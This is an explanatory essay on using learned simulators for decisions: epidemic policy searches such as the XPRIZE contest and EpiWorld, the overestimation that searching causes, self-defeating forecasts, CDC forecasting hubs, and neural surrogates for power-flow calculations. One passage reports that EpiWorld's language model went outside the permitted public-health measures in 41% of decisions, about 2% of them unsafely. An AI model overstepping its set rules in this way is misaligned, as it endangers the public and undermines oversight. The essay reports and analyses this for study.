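The rule removes only part of the bias. In the two-region example, the best fit the rule allows is that closing schools has no effect, which is still wrong. The h branch probably helps more, because it takes in recent growth and so lets the network in effect compare regions where cases were rising equally fast but only some governments acted. But governments also act on things that case counts don't show, such as full hospitals or bad news from a neighbouring country. The bias can also run the other way. If frightened people start staying at home in the same week that the government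 closes schools, the network attributes both effects to the closure.

Governments also often imposed several restrictions at once, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, as with sea temperature and carbon dioxide in the climate records. The finding about schools and workplaces therefore depends on the network having attributed the right share of the effect to each restriction, and testing on held-out cases can't confirm that it did.

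### The XPRIZE contest

XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, turned Cognizant's idea into the Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020–21. The first phase was a fair test of forecasting because no team could fit its model to the cases used to judge it. Teams had to submit their predictors by 22 December 2020, and the organisers then compared the forecasts with new cases over the next three weeks in more than 200 regions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?*

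In the second phase, teams submitted programs that recommended schedules for 12 kinds of restriction. The organisers could not score these schedules against real outcomes, because a region can follow only one schedule at a time. IEEE Spectrum reported a plan to score them with a combination of the best predictors from the first phase, but the organisers instead used their own standard predictor, a version of Cognizant's, according to Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*. The contest's code repository, *covid xprize*, also gave teams a trained standard predictor for developing their policies, so they could tune those policies to the simulator used to score them.

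Valencia IA4COVID, a Spanish team, won first place among 48 finalists from 17 countries, and JSI vs COVID, from Slovenia, came second. Each of the two received $250,000 (XPRIZE, *Pandemic Response Challenge*). The judges used a standard predictor to decide whose policies were best, although the Spanish team (Lozano and colleagues) had a better one. Their predictor's average error over three weeks was 126 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 158 for the standard predictor.

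The team's method took advantage of a regularity in that predictor. If the same restrictions stayed in place for about 21 days, predicted growth settled at the same value in every region. The team could work out the effect of a combination of restrictions once and use it everywhere, and it did this for 54,652 of the 7.8 million possible combinations. The regularity very likely comes from the predictor's design, because the network's only information about a region is its past growth and restrictions. Using it was a sensible way to win the contest, but a government can't count on it because real regions respond differently to the same rules, as Italy had shown.

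Lozano and colleagues say they could not check their policies against the truth. The Valencian government used their forecasts during the wave of December 2020 to February 2021, but the team listed developing the policy program within the government as future work. XPRIZE says the Slovenian team's forecasts also informed public health leaders.

Cognizant later extended the search in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained neural networks to imitate all 169 policy programs from the contest, then bred them for 100 generations. The resulting networks improved on about 75% of the best trade-offs among the imitations. Every policy was scored by the same standard predictor, which had been trained on the real-world data, so the abstract overstates the evaluation somewhat by calling it "based on real-world data". The researchers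 do warn that a simulator's errors can compound when people apply such policies in the real world.

### How much a search overstates its best policy

Model exploitation results from picking the highest of many noisy estimates, so it occurs even when the search algorithm has no flaw. Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose that N policies are equally good, and that the simulator's estimate of each one has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The search returns the policy with the largest error in its favour. The chance that all N errors are below some value x is

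P(largest error < x) = Φ(x / s)^N

where Φ(x / s) is the chance that a single error is below x. For x = 2.5s that chance is 99.4%. With 100 policies, the chance that all the errors are below 2.5s is 0.994 multiplied by itself 100 times, or only about 54%. The average of the largest error works out as follows:

| Number of policies | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s |
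| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

If each plan would prevent 1,000 hospital admissions and s is 100, the winning plan out of 100 will appear to prevent about 1,250. The winning plan out of 1,000 will appear to prevent about 1,320, even though it would still prevent only 1,000.

Real plans differ in quality, and then a search is worth something. Suppose that the true benefits of the 100 plans are also normally distributed, with standard deviation t. On average, the share of the winner's apparent advantage over a typical plan that is real is

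real share = t² / (t² + s²)

With t = 100 admissions, the results depend on the size of the simulator's errors like this:

| Simulator's error, s | Apparent advantage of the chosen plan | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 251 |
| 100 | 355 | 177 |
| 300 | 793 | 79 |

The policy found by searching the worst simulator has the best predicted outcome and the worst actual one. A health ministry that compared policies found in several simulators and chose the one with the best predicted outcome could easily choose the worst policy.

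Real errors are not independent, which can make the search's result more or less reliable. The simulator will make nearly the same error on two school closures that start a day apart, so 27,500 bred policies count as far fewer independent ones. But errors also tend to be larger for policies unlike those in the training data. An evolutionary search breeds from whatever scores well, so once it finds a family of policies that the simulator scores too highly, it will produce more of them.

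### EpiWorld

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the evolutionary search with a large language model. For each US state and week, fixed rules based on public-health protocols determine which measures are permissible. Standard formulas then estimate quantities such as how fast the disease is spreading. The language model uses this information to propose restrictions, with reasons, and a learned simulator predicts the resulting hospitalisations, cases and deaths. After a batch of simulated runs, another program compares outcomes across states and stores "lessons", which adjust the formulas in later runs.

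The researchers tested EpiWorld on one real dataset and two simulated ones. For the real dataset, they trained the simulator on US state data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested it on the Omicron wave of early 2022. The simulated datasets came from mechanistic epidemic models of COVID-19 and influenza.

The researchers compared EpiWorld with three earlier methods, which they rebuilt and ran in EpiWorld's simulator. EpiPolicy-RL and EpidRLearn use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that score well. ADIOS uses an evolutionary search. The table shows how much each method reduced hospitalisations over eight weeks, compared with the historical policies (or, for the simulated data, the reference policies).

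| Method | Omicron, scored in the learned simulator | Simulated COVID-19, scored in the learned simulator | Simulated COVID-19, scored in the mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL | 22.2% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| ADIOS | 33.4% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| EpidRLearn | 37.5% | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| EpiWorld, language model only | 46.0% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| EpiWorld without lessons | 48.0% | 17.8% | 19.6% |
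| EpiWorld with lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 25.5% |

The headline reduction of up to 59% is the Omicron figure. It comes from the learned simulator, and no state enacted the policies. The abstract also mentions an average reduction of about 16% across six language models, which instead measures the gain from adding the tools and lessons to a language model on the simulated COVID-19 data. That gain ranges from 1% for GPT-5 to 30% for GPT-4o.

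A policy might do well by exploiting the simulator, so Memon and colleagues reran the simulated COVID-19 policies in the mechanistic model that had generated the training data. The ranking stayed the same, and EpiWorld's advantage grew slightly. For that dataset, this is good evidence against serious exploitation.

The result on simulated data is much weaker evidence about the 59%. On the simulated data, a policy is one of five levels of strictness each week. On the real data, it is a setting for each of 13 measures, which allows about 52 million combinations, so far more policies could have falsely good scores. The simulated restrictions also followed dates taken from real stay-at-home orders, so simulated governments did not respond to simulated cases. In the real records, governments did respond to cases. The researchers call this "policy-endogenous" dynamics but describe no correction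 for it, and their simulator has no equivalent of Cognizant's rule that stricter measures can't look harmful.

Another problem is that it is hard to tell how much of the step from 48% to 59%, which comes from the lessons, reflects better policy. The researchers explain in an appendix that their simulator overpredicts Omicron hospitalisations, and that one lesson helps because its downward adjustment corrects this. The lessons had partly adapted to the errors of one simulator. When the researchers used the Omicron lessons with the learned simulator for the synthetic COVID-19 data, which underpredicts, hospitalisations were 12.1% higher than without them.

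The protocol rules are also looser in practice than in the design. Of 2,640 decisions on the real data, 41% went outside the permitted measures. Most of these only kept masks and testing in place while a wave was receding, but about 2% of all decisions departed from the rules unsafely, and the system would refer those to a human.

### A case with a true solver

Researchers can rerun a simulated fluid under different policies as often as they like, which is impossible with the Omicron wave. Plotzki and Peitz (2026) used this in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* to measure what a search loses by relying on a learned simulator.

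They studied a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. Warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, forming rotating cells that carry heat upwards. A controller adjusts 12 heaters along the bottom to reduce this heat transport, which is measured on a scale where 1 means that heat moves only by conduction. The uncontrolled fluid averages 4.00. A physics-based solver calculates the flow accurately, but training a controller in it took more than four hours. The learned simulator ran about 26 times as fast.

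The researchers trained one version of the learned simulator on flows in which the heaters had changed at random. Random settings don't depend on the state of the fluid, so these data avoid the bias that epidemic records have because governments react to cases. Random carbon dioxide levels fixed a similar problem in the climate emulator. But the best controllers merge the fluid's four cells into two, which takes a coordinated sequence of heater settings that random changes almost never produce. The training data therefore included hardly any flows with two cells, and the simulator could not predict them.

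They trained a second version on data from the true solver under a controller that was improving at the same time, so that it learned from the states that good control creates. They then tested the resulting controllers in the true solver:

| Where the controller trained | Heat transport | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator trained on random actions | 3.31 | 6 minutes |
| Simulator trained on the controller's own actions | 2.97 | 17 minutes |
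| True solver | 2.74 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Random-action simulator, then true solver | 2.73 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Own-action simulator, then true solver | 2.75 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The controller trained in the random-action simulator achieved only 55% of the possible improvement, and further training there didn't help. The one trained in the second version achieved 82%. Finishing the training in the solver closed the gap in both cases and still saved time.

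The percentages come from a single system with fairly gentle convection and won't carry over to epidemics, but the mechanism probably will. A policy that works very well creates conditions that the records lack, such as a city with few cases and open workplaces in the middle of a pandemic wave, and the simulator's predictions are least reliable under those conditions.

### Remedies and their limits

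The most direct remedy, which worked for the fluid, is to try the policy, record what happens and retrain the simulator on the results. Cognizant's design includes this loop, but Miikkulainen and colleagues note that the policy had not been applied in the real world. With an epidemic, each round takes weeks and exposes people to the simulator's mistakes. A government could limit the harm by starting with a few regions, and choosing them at random would also avoid the bias in data from policies set in response to cases. The old data should stay in the training set, because in the fluid study the simulator trained on the controller's own actions became worse at predicting the ordinary four-cell flow.

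A cheaper remedy is to make the search avoid policies that the simulator is unsure about. Engineers train several simulators that differ in their random starting weights and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

score = average predicted benefit − k × spread of the predictions

Suppose plan A is expected to prevent 1,300 admissions with a spread of 200, and plan B 1,200 with a spread of 50. With k = 1, A scores 1,100 and B scores 1,150, so the search picks B. A larger k makes the search more cautious, and with a very large k it will rarely pick anything that governments haven't already tried.

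Neither Cognizant nor EpiWorld used such a penalty, though both estimated uncertainty. Cognizant's 2020 system showed users a wide range of possible outcomes for policies with few restrictions, because countries had only just begun to lift theirs, but its search ignored that range. EpiWorld trained five simulators and found that they disagreed most where the errors were largest, which a penalty requires. But their 95% ranges contained the actual outcome only about 68% of the time. A penalty also can't catch an error that all the simulators share, like the one shared by the networks trained without strong cyclones. If every policy is equally uncertain, as in the example of 100 equal plans, the penalty doesn't change the ranking.

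The third remedy is to score the chosen policy again in a simulator that played no part in the search. In the example, a second simulator with independent errors would on average give the winning plan its true value of 1,000 admissions, not 1,250, so the ministry would at least know what to expect. The ministry could also rescore the ten best plans in the second simulator and choose the best of those. Picking the best of ten again adds an overestimate of up to 1.5s, so the final figure should come from a third simulator.

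It is hard to find a second simulator whose errors are independent of the learned simulator's. The mechanistic model that Memon and colleagues used for their check had generated the training data, so they could test whether the learned simulator had copied that model well, but not whether the model's assumptions were right. For the Omicron policies, another candidate was a version of epidemia, a partly mechanistic model that they had used as a forecasting baseline and that also takes restrictions as an input. In their results, epidemia predicted Omicron peaks better than EpiWorld's simulator, with an error of 0.310 against 0.414 on a logarithmic scale, although they write that EpiWorld's simulator predicted peaks better than every baseline on all three datasets.

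Rerunning the policies in epidemia would be a useful test of the 59% figure, and a disagreement would be a good reason not to act. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the researchers estimated the effect of restrictions in epidemia by comparing past epidemic growth with how strict the rules were, using records from governments that tightened the rules when cases rose.

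## Epidemic forecasts that change the epidemic

Policy searches in learned models have had little visible effect on real epidemics, but projections from an older kind of model helped change British policy within days. Report 9, published on 16 March 2020 by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, projected that COVID-19 would overwhelm the country's hospitals within weeks unless the government took drastic action. The government acted, and the epidemic then departed from the report's worst case, so comparing the two is not a fair test of the model.

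The Imperial team used CovidSim, a mechanistic epidemic model that simulates individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community, and computes infections from those contacts. This section includes CovidSim, although it is not a learned simulator, because researchers have traced its influence in unusual detail. Learned simulators have the same problem, since people respond to a published forecast whatever kind of model produced it.

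### How the report may have influenced events

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how the report may have influenced the epidemic through scientific advisers, through ministers and through the public.

The advisers sat on SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. In early March SAGE was still giving ministers a range of measures to choose from. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately. One graph in the paper compared projected demand for intensive care with the number of beds available. Some advisers may not have realised until then how large the gap was.

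The report's effect on ministers is easier to see. Right after it came out, the government abandoned its strategy of slowing the epidemic without trying to suppress it. Within days it had adopted almost all the measures the Imperial team recommended. Rising case numbers might have forced a similar change a little later, so the report may mainly have made the change happen sooner.

The effect of the projections on the public is more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before any government told them to, but they also had case counts and news reports to guide them. Nobody has separated the effect of the projections from that of the news, whereas researchers have measured how electricity users respond to forecasts of peak demand.

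### The arithmetic of a self-defeating forecast

Suppose an epidemic would peak at 100 hospital patients if nobody heard a forecast, and that people cut their contacts more when the forecast is higher:

actual peak = 100 − 0.5 × forecast peak

The forecaster publishes 100, people stay at home, and the peak is 50. The forecast now looks twice as high as it should have been. If the forecaster had published 50 instead, people would have relaxed and the peak would have been 75. Correcting the forecast to 75 gives a peak of 62.5. Each correction overshoots, but by half as much as the one before, and the forecasts settle where forecast and outcome are equal:

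forecast = 100 − 0.5 × forecast, so forecast = 100 / 1.5 = 66.7

The 0.5 is the response factor, the amount by which the peak falls for each unit of forecast. If it is larger than 1, repeated correction makes the forecasts worse:

| Attempt | Forecast, factor 0.5 | Actual peak | Forecast, factor 1.2 | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 52 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 52 | 37.6 |
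| 4 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 37.6 | 54.9 |

With a factor of 1.2, a forecast of 45.5 would come true, but each correction moves the forecast further from it. A forecaster could still reach it by setting each new forecast to the average of the last forecast and the last outcome. Starting from 50, the next forecasts would be 45 and then 45.5.

Nobody can rerun a real epidemic, but forecasters make a similar correction when they issue new numbers every week as a wave builds. A learned model retrained after each season also trains on peaks that earlier warnings may have lowered. If its training data include the peak of 50 but not the warning, it will underestimate the disease's severity.

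The false forecast of 100 led to a peak of 50 patients, while the accurate forecast of 66.7 led to a higher peak of 66.7. But exaggerating can make later epidemics worse, because people remember forecasts that did not come true. Suppose the false alarm halves the response factor to 0.25 in the next epidemic. A second forecast of 100 then leads to a peak of 75, and an accurate forecast of 80 leads to a peak of 80. Both peaks are higher than the 66.7 that an accurate forecast would have produced if the response factor had stayed at 0.5.

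Similarly, van Basshuysen and colleagues think that doubts about the Imperial projections may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to impose a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when SAGE was calling for one. They accept that people can judge a model afterwards partly by its effects, but they reject designing a model to push people towards a chosen outcome. A low peak also isn't the only outcome that matters, and the example leaves out the harm from closed schools and lost work.

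### Feedback in a simulated epidemic

In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) built this feedback into a standard mechanistic model. The model divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. Infections grow with the contact rate, which is usually fixed. In this version, the contact rate fell as people became more alarmed, and the researchers varied how quickly it fell.

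When people responded quickly to the current number of infections, the peak was about 8% lower than without any response, compared with about 12% lower when they responded to a forecast of the peak. The forecast probably works better because it is already high early on, when there are still few infections to react to. People could also respond more slowly and still get most of the benefit.

The researchers then multiplied the forecasts by factors between 0.4 and 1.6. Overestimates lowered the peak further and underestimates raised it, as in the arithmetic example. When people responded very slowly, errors in either direction had little effect.

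These results illustrate a mechanism but can't show how large it is in reality. Record and Pershing assumed that a higher forecast always means fewer contacts, so responding to a forecast could only help. Their simulated population never lost trust, and staying at home had no downsides. The forecasts were also calculated as if the contact rate would stay at its current level, so even those that the researchers did not scale up or down did not account for the response they would cause.

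### Stable models and optimal models

Economists worked out in the 1950s when a public forecast can come true even though people respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph that has the forecast on one axis and the outcome on the other, both running from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, so if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true. This result answered Morgenstern's claim that public economic forecasting was impossible, but it didn't show forecasters how to find such a forecast.

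The modern theory replaces the single number with a trained model. Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people are responding to that model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on D(θ), the data that this model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. Engineers can check stability by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does any better on those data. They can't check optimality this way, because they generally can't tell from one model's data how people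 would have responded to another model.

Retraining repeatedly on the latest data leads to a stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the weights change. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

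In the hospital example, the model is a single number, the forecast, and the loss is the squared error. Then γ and β are both 2, and ε is the response factor. The condition is therefore that the response factor is below 1, and a factor of 0.5 halves the distance each time, as in the table. The theorem generally does not apply to neural networks, because it requires a loss with a single minimum and with curvature above a fixed positive value everywhere.

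### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can find calibrated forecasts without such conditions, even when people's response jumps at a threshold. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

One suitable algorithm corrects for its past errors. For each forecast it could issue, it adds up those errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to occasions when the circumstances and the forecast were similar. If low forecasts have turned out too low and high ones too high, the sum is positive at the low end and negative at the high end, and the algorithm issues the forecast in between where the sum is zero. After many rounds, the finished forecaster randomly picks one of the rules from earlier rounds for each new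 forecast. The remaining miscalibration is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can be nearly worthless. Suppose that an event's probability depends on the published probability p as follows:

probability of the event = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

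No single published probability exactly matches how often the event then happens. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is calibrated, or right on average, because the event happens half the time. The average squared error of this forecast is about 0.25, which is the same as for predicting a coin toss and the largest of any possible forecast. If the forecaster published 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be only 0.01. Publishing 100% would give the same error.

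Forecasts of a fever medicine shortage might be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a shortage stock up. If so, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but the first almost prevents the shortage and the second almost guarantees it. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the 0% forecast.

The proof also fits epidemics poorly. It requires many rounds in which people respond to forecasts in the same way, and it assumes that a forecast changes the outcome but not the starting conditions for later forecasts. In an epidemic, people who stay home because of one week's forecast lower the case counts used for the next.

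### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A medical prediction model can remain accurate because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

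Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that the hospital used to treat them all:

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50 | 30 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because 20 more patients with a poor outlook died. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

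Checking calibration would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. The model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive, but predictions also turn out wrong when doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

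The hospital forecast of 66.7 fits this result. It is correct once people have heard it, but it would have looked badly wrong against records of earlier epidemics that peaked at 100 without a forecast. A forecaster who chose models by their fit to those records would have rejected the model that produced it.

The best test, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A national epidemic forecast is hard to test this way because anyone can read it online. A health ministry could still run such a trial on a forecast for local officials, for instance by sending it to half of the districts at first.

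### Projections that depend on an action

A forecaster can avoid part of the feedback by publishing projections, which are predictions that depend on a stated action, such as "the peak will be 100 if schools stay open and 50 if they close". Publishing this may change what the government does, but it doesn't make either half of the statement false. The Imperial team published projections for several combinations of policies. Its most extreme projection, 500,000 deaths in Britain, assumed that nobody did anything. White, who worked with van Basshuysen on the study of Report 9, cites Ferguson's remark that this was "never really going to happen".

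A projection that assumes a particular policy can still be inaccurate, because a policy does not fully determine what people do. For much of the pandemic, Germany allowed a household to meet one other person. People could obey this rule by seeing the same friend every time or a different friend every night, but the virus spreads much further in the second case. CovidSim's results were especially sensitive to the parameter for how well social distancing works. The effectiveness of distancing depended on how seriously people took the threat, which the published projections may have influenced.

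Modellers could make the projection depend on the number of contacts instead of the policy. That would remove much of the feedback, but ministers would then have to guess how many contacts each policy would lead to. Modellers could also represent people's behaviour directly, as some economists do, so that the scenario without new rules includes the precautions people take on their own.

Learned models face a further obstacle, because ordinary epidemic records can mislead them about the effect of a policy, as in the policy searches.

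Scoring projections is difficult because at most one of the assumed actions happens. Suppose a model projects a peak of 100 without school closures and 50 with them, the government closes schools, and the peak is 60. The projection for closures was off by only 10, but the government acted on the projected benefit of closures, which was 50. If the peak without closures would have been 70, the actual benefit was 10, and the model overestimated it by 40.

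Evaluators can do three things about this:

- They can score only the scenario closest to what happened. This is easy, but it leaves the other scenario untested.
- They can rerun the model afterwards with the actual policies and the measured contacts as inputs. This separates errors about the disease from errors about behaviour, as long as nobody adjusts the model to the outcome first.
- They can score the difference between scenarios, an approach van Basshuysen and colleagues discuss. This is closest to what the minister needs, but someone has to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

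That estimate usually comes from comparison with a similar region that didn't close its schools. If that region peaked at 110, the estimated benefit is 110 − 60 = 50, and the model was right about the benefit even though both of its projections were 10 too low. The comparison fails if people in the other region also stayed at home, or if its government kept schools open because the outbreak there was milder. Choosing at random which regions close first would solve the second problem but not the first.

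### Learned models in the forecasting hubs

Researchers can test forecasts of ordinary winter epidemics much more directly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs forecasting hubs, where research teams submit predictions every week before the outcomes are known. The flu hub, FluSight, began with the 2013/14 season. Teams now predict national and state hospital admissions, and CDC combines their predictions into an ensemble.

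The hubs rank forecasts mainly by the weighted interval score, which is lower for better forecasts. For an interval meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is

width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

If a team forecasts 100 to 200 admissions and 230 occur, the score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. An interval of 80 to 240 would have scored 160. The full score is a weighted average over several such intervals, with smaller penalties for misses on narrower ones, plus the error of the middle forecast.

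Learned models do not generally outperform other types in these contests. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons up to 2024/25 and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning models before the pandemic, but they have not done so consistently in recent seasons. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

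Individual learned models can forecast very well, though their rank may depend on the measure. Influpaint uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to fill in the missing weeks of an epidemic. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), it ranked first of 36 models in 2024–25 on the absolute interval score but eleventh on the relative version.

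Google built a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them and improves the best ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) tested it on COVID-19 admissions in 2024/25, after that season's data were available. The system's average score was 25.9 (lower is better), 11% better than the 29.1 for CDC's ensemble.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) traced almost all of this improvement to a flaw in the test. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the latest figure available to a forecaster can be far from the final one. The hub's teams had only the first figures, while Google's model received the corrected ones, which in effect gave it part of the answer. Google's model scored 31% better than the ensemble where the latest figure later changed by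 more than a quarter, but the two were equally good where it changed by at most 1%.

Google then entered a revised system in the hubs during the 2025–26 season, where it had to forecast in real time and could not see later corrections. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes this test. Bracher and Funk report that the system topped the leaderboards for all three diseases: flu, COVID-19 and RSV, a virus most dangerous to infants and old people. This is much better evidence than the earlier test, although it covers only one season. It doesn't show that one kind of learned model is better than another, because the system combined programs that used quite different methods.

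By December 2026, Google's system was one of many contributors to the flu ensemble. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 53 forecasts from 43 groups. The ensemble predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 flu admissions nationally for the week ending 19 December. That is a wide range for a hospital manager arranging staff, since the top is nearly four times the bottom. Fewer than 80% of hospitals nationwide had reported complete data for the latest week, so the forecasters were again working with figures that might change.

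The feedback from these forecasts is probably small because they reach only a few weeks ahead, flu is familiar, and many responses do not affect how many people fall ill. A hospital that adds beds or postpones operations because of a forecast will have about as many flu patients as it would have had anyway. Its manager can use the forecast like a hurricane warning and judge it by its past scores. Those scores become less informative if the same forecast persuades many people to stay at home or get vaccinated.

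Past scores are also a weaker guide when an epidemic changes direction. CDC cautions that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the overall peak fell within the range expected in the agency's longer-range outlook, but the individual diseases did not follow the course that experts had expected. A new pandemic would bring both sudden changes and a strong public response, but most of the hubs' scores come from ordinary flu seasons, which have little of either.

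## Neural networks that stand in for power-flow calculations

Unlike a health ministry considering a school closure, a grid operator can test a decision before it takes effect. Engineers know the equations that govern the flow of electricity, so they can check a proposed set of generator outputs within seconds. Neural networks can propose these outputs faster than conventional software, but their proposals often break the grid's physical limits and still need to be checked with the exact equations.

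### The cheapest settings within the limits

A transmission grid consists of junctions, called buses, joined by high-voltage lines. AC optimal power flow is the search for the cheapest workable generator settings in an alternating-current (AC) grid. Alternating current carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as heating a room. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing any work, but the grid needs it to maintain its voltages.

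Li, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning*, write the problem out in full. In simplified form, the task is to

minimise the total of cost(P_g) over all generators

subject to these conditions:

- at every bus, power generated − power demanded = power flowing out along the lines (for active and reactive power separately);
- at every bus, V_min ≤ V ≤ V_max;
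- on every line, P² + Q² ≤ S_max².

Here P_g is a generator's output, V is the voltage at a bus, P and Q are the active and reactive power on a line, and S_max is the most the line can carry without overheating. Each generator also has its own upper and lower limits.

The line flows make this hard. Ignoring losses, the active power flowing from bus 1 to bus 2 is

P = b × V₁ × V₂ × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where b measures how easily the line carries power and the angles θ describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus. No formula gives the cheapest settings directly, so a conventional solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Engineers often use a shortcut called the DC approximation, which treats all voltages as normal and replaces the sine with the angle itself. It is fast, but it gives no voltages and no reactive power.

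*GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional solver took 24 seconds on a 2,000-bus model of Texas at ordinary demand, and 83 seconds when demand rose by less than 10%. Microsoft Research's *GridFM* reports solve times of minutes to hours for real grids with tens of thousands of components. Engineers also need to solve many cases, one for each line or generator that might fail. At 24 seconds each, 3,000 cases would take 20 hours on one processor.

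Engineers train a neural network on thousands of cases solved in advance, so that it can predict a conventional solver's answer from the pattern of demand. The trained network produces its answer in a single pass, whereas the solver improves its answer step by step. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) describes an early attempt at the easier power-flow problem, calculating voltages and line flows when the generator settings are fixed. The network's errors were about 1% on a 30-bus grid and 2% on a 118-bus grid.

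### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a city in the south needs 150 MW. A northern generator produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour and a southern one at $50, and the line from north to south can carry 100 MW. The best plan uses the northern generator up to the line's limit. Two neural networks each miss this plan by 10 MW:

| Settings | North | South | Cost per hour | Error in cost | Load on the line |
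|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,500 | 0 | 100% |
| Network A | 90 MW | 60 MW | $4,800 | 6.7% | 90% |
| Network B | 110 MW | 40 MW | $4,200 | 6.7% | 110% |

The two networks have the same error in both the settings and the cost, but only B's plan overloads the line. B's plan is cheaper than the best plan because it breaks the limit. A program that kept the cheaper proposal would choose B's, much as a policy search favours plans that its simulator scores too highly.

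Averaging over a large grid hides the problem further. If B's line is one of 1,000 and the predicted flows on the other 999 are exactly right, the average error is 0.01 MW per line. But an overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it. If that happens, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which can also overload.

### Bounding the worst case

Testing more cases helps only so far, because the worst demand pattern may not be among them. Formal verification instead calculates a limit on the violation for every demand within a range. Suppose a tiny neural network predicts the flow on a line from a demand d between 60 and 100 MW:

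flow = 50 + max(0, d − 60) + max(0, 100 − d)

The line can carry 100 MW. A program that bounds each part separately finds that neither "max" term can exceed 40, so the flow is at most 130. This bound is correct but too high, because one term falls as the other rises and the flow is always 90. Splitting the demand range into four equal parts gives a tighter bound. For demand between 60 and 70, the first term is at most 10 and the second at most 40, so the flow is at most 100. The other three quarters give the same result. The predicted flow therefore never exceeds the limit for any demand from 60 to 100 MW, including values that nobody tested.

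Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use CROWN, a family of methods that bound each part with a straight line in d instead of a constant. In this example, CROWN would find the true maximum of 90 at once. In a real network, many terms switch on partway through the range. A straight line fits those terms loosely, so the program still has to split the range to get a tight bound.

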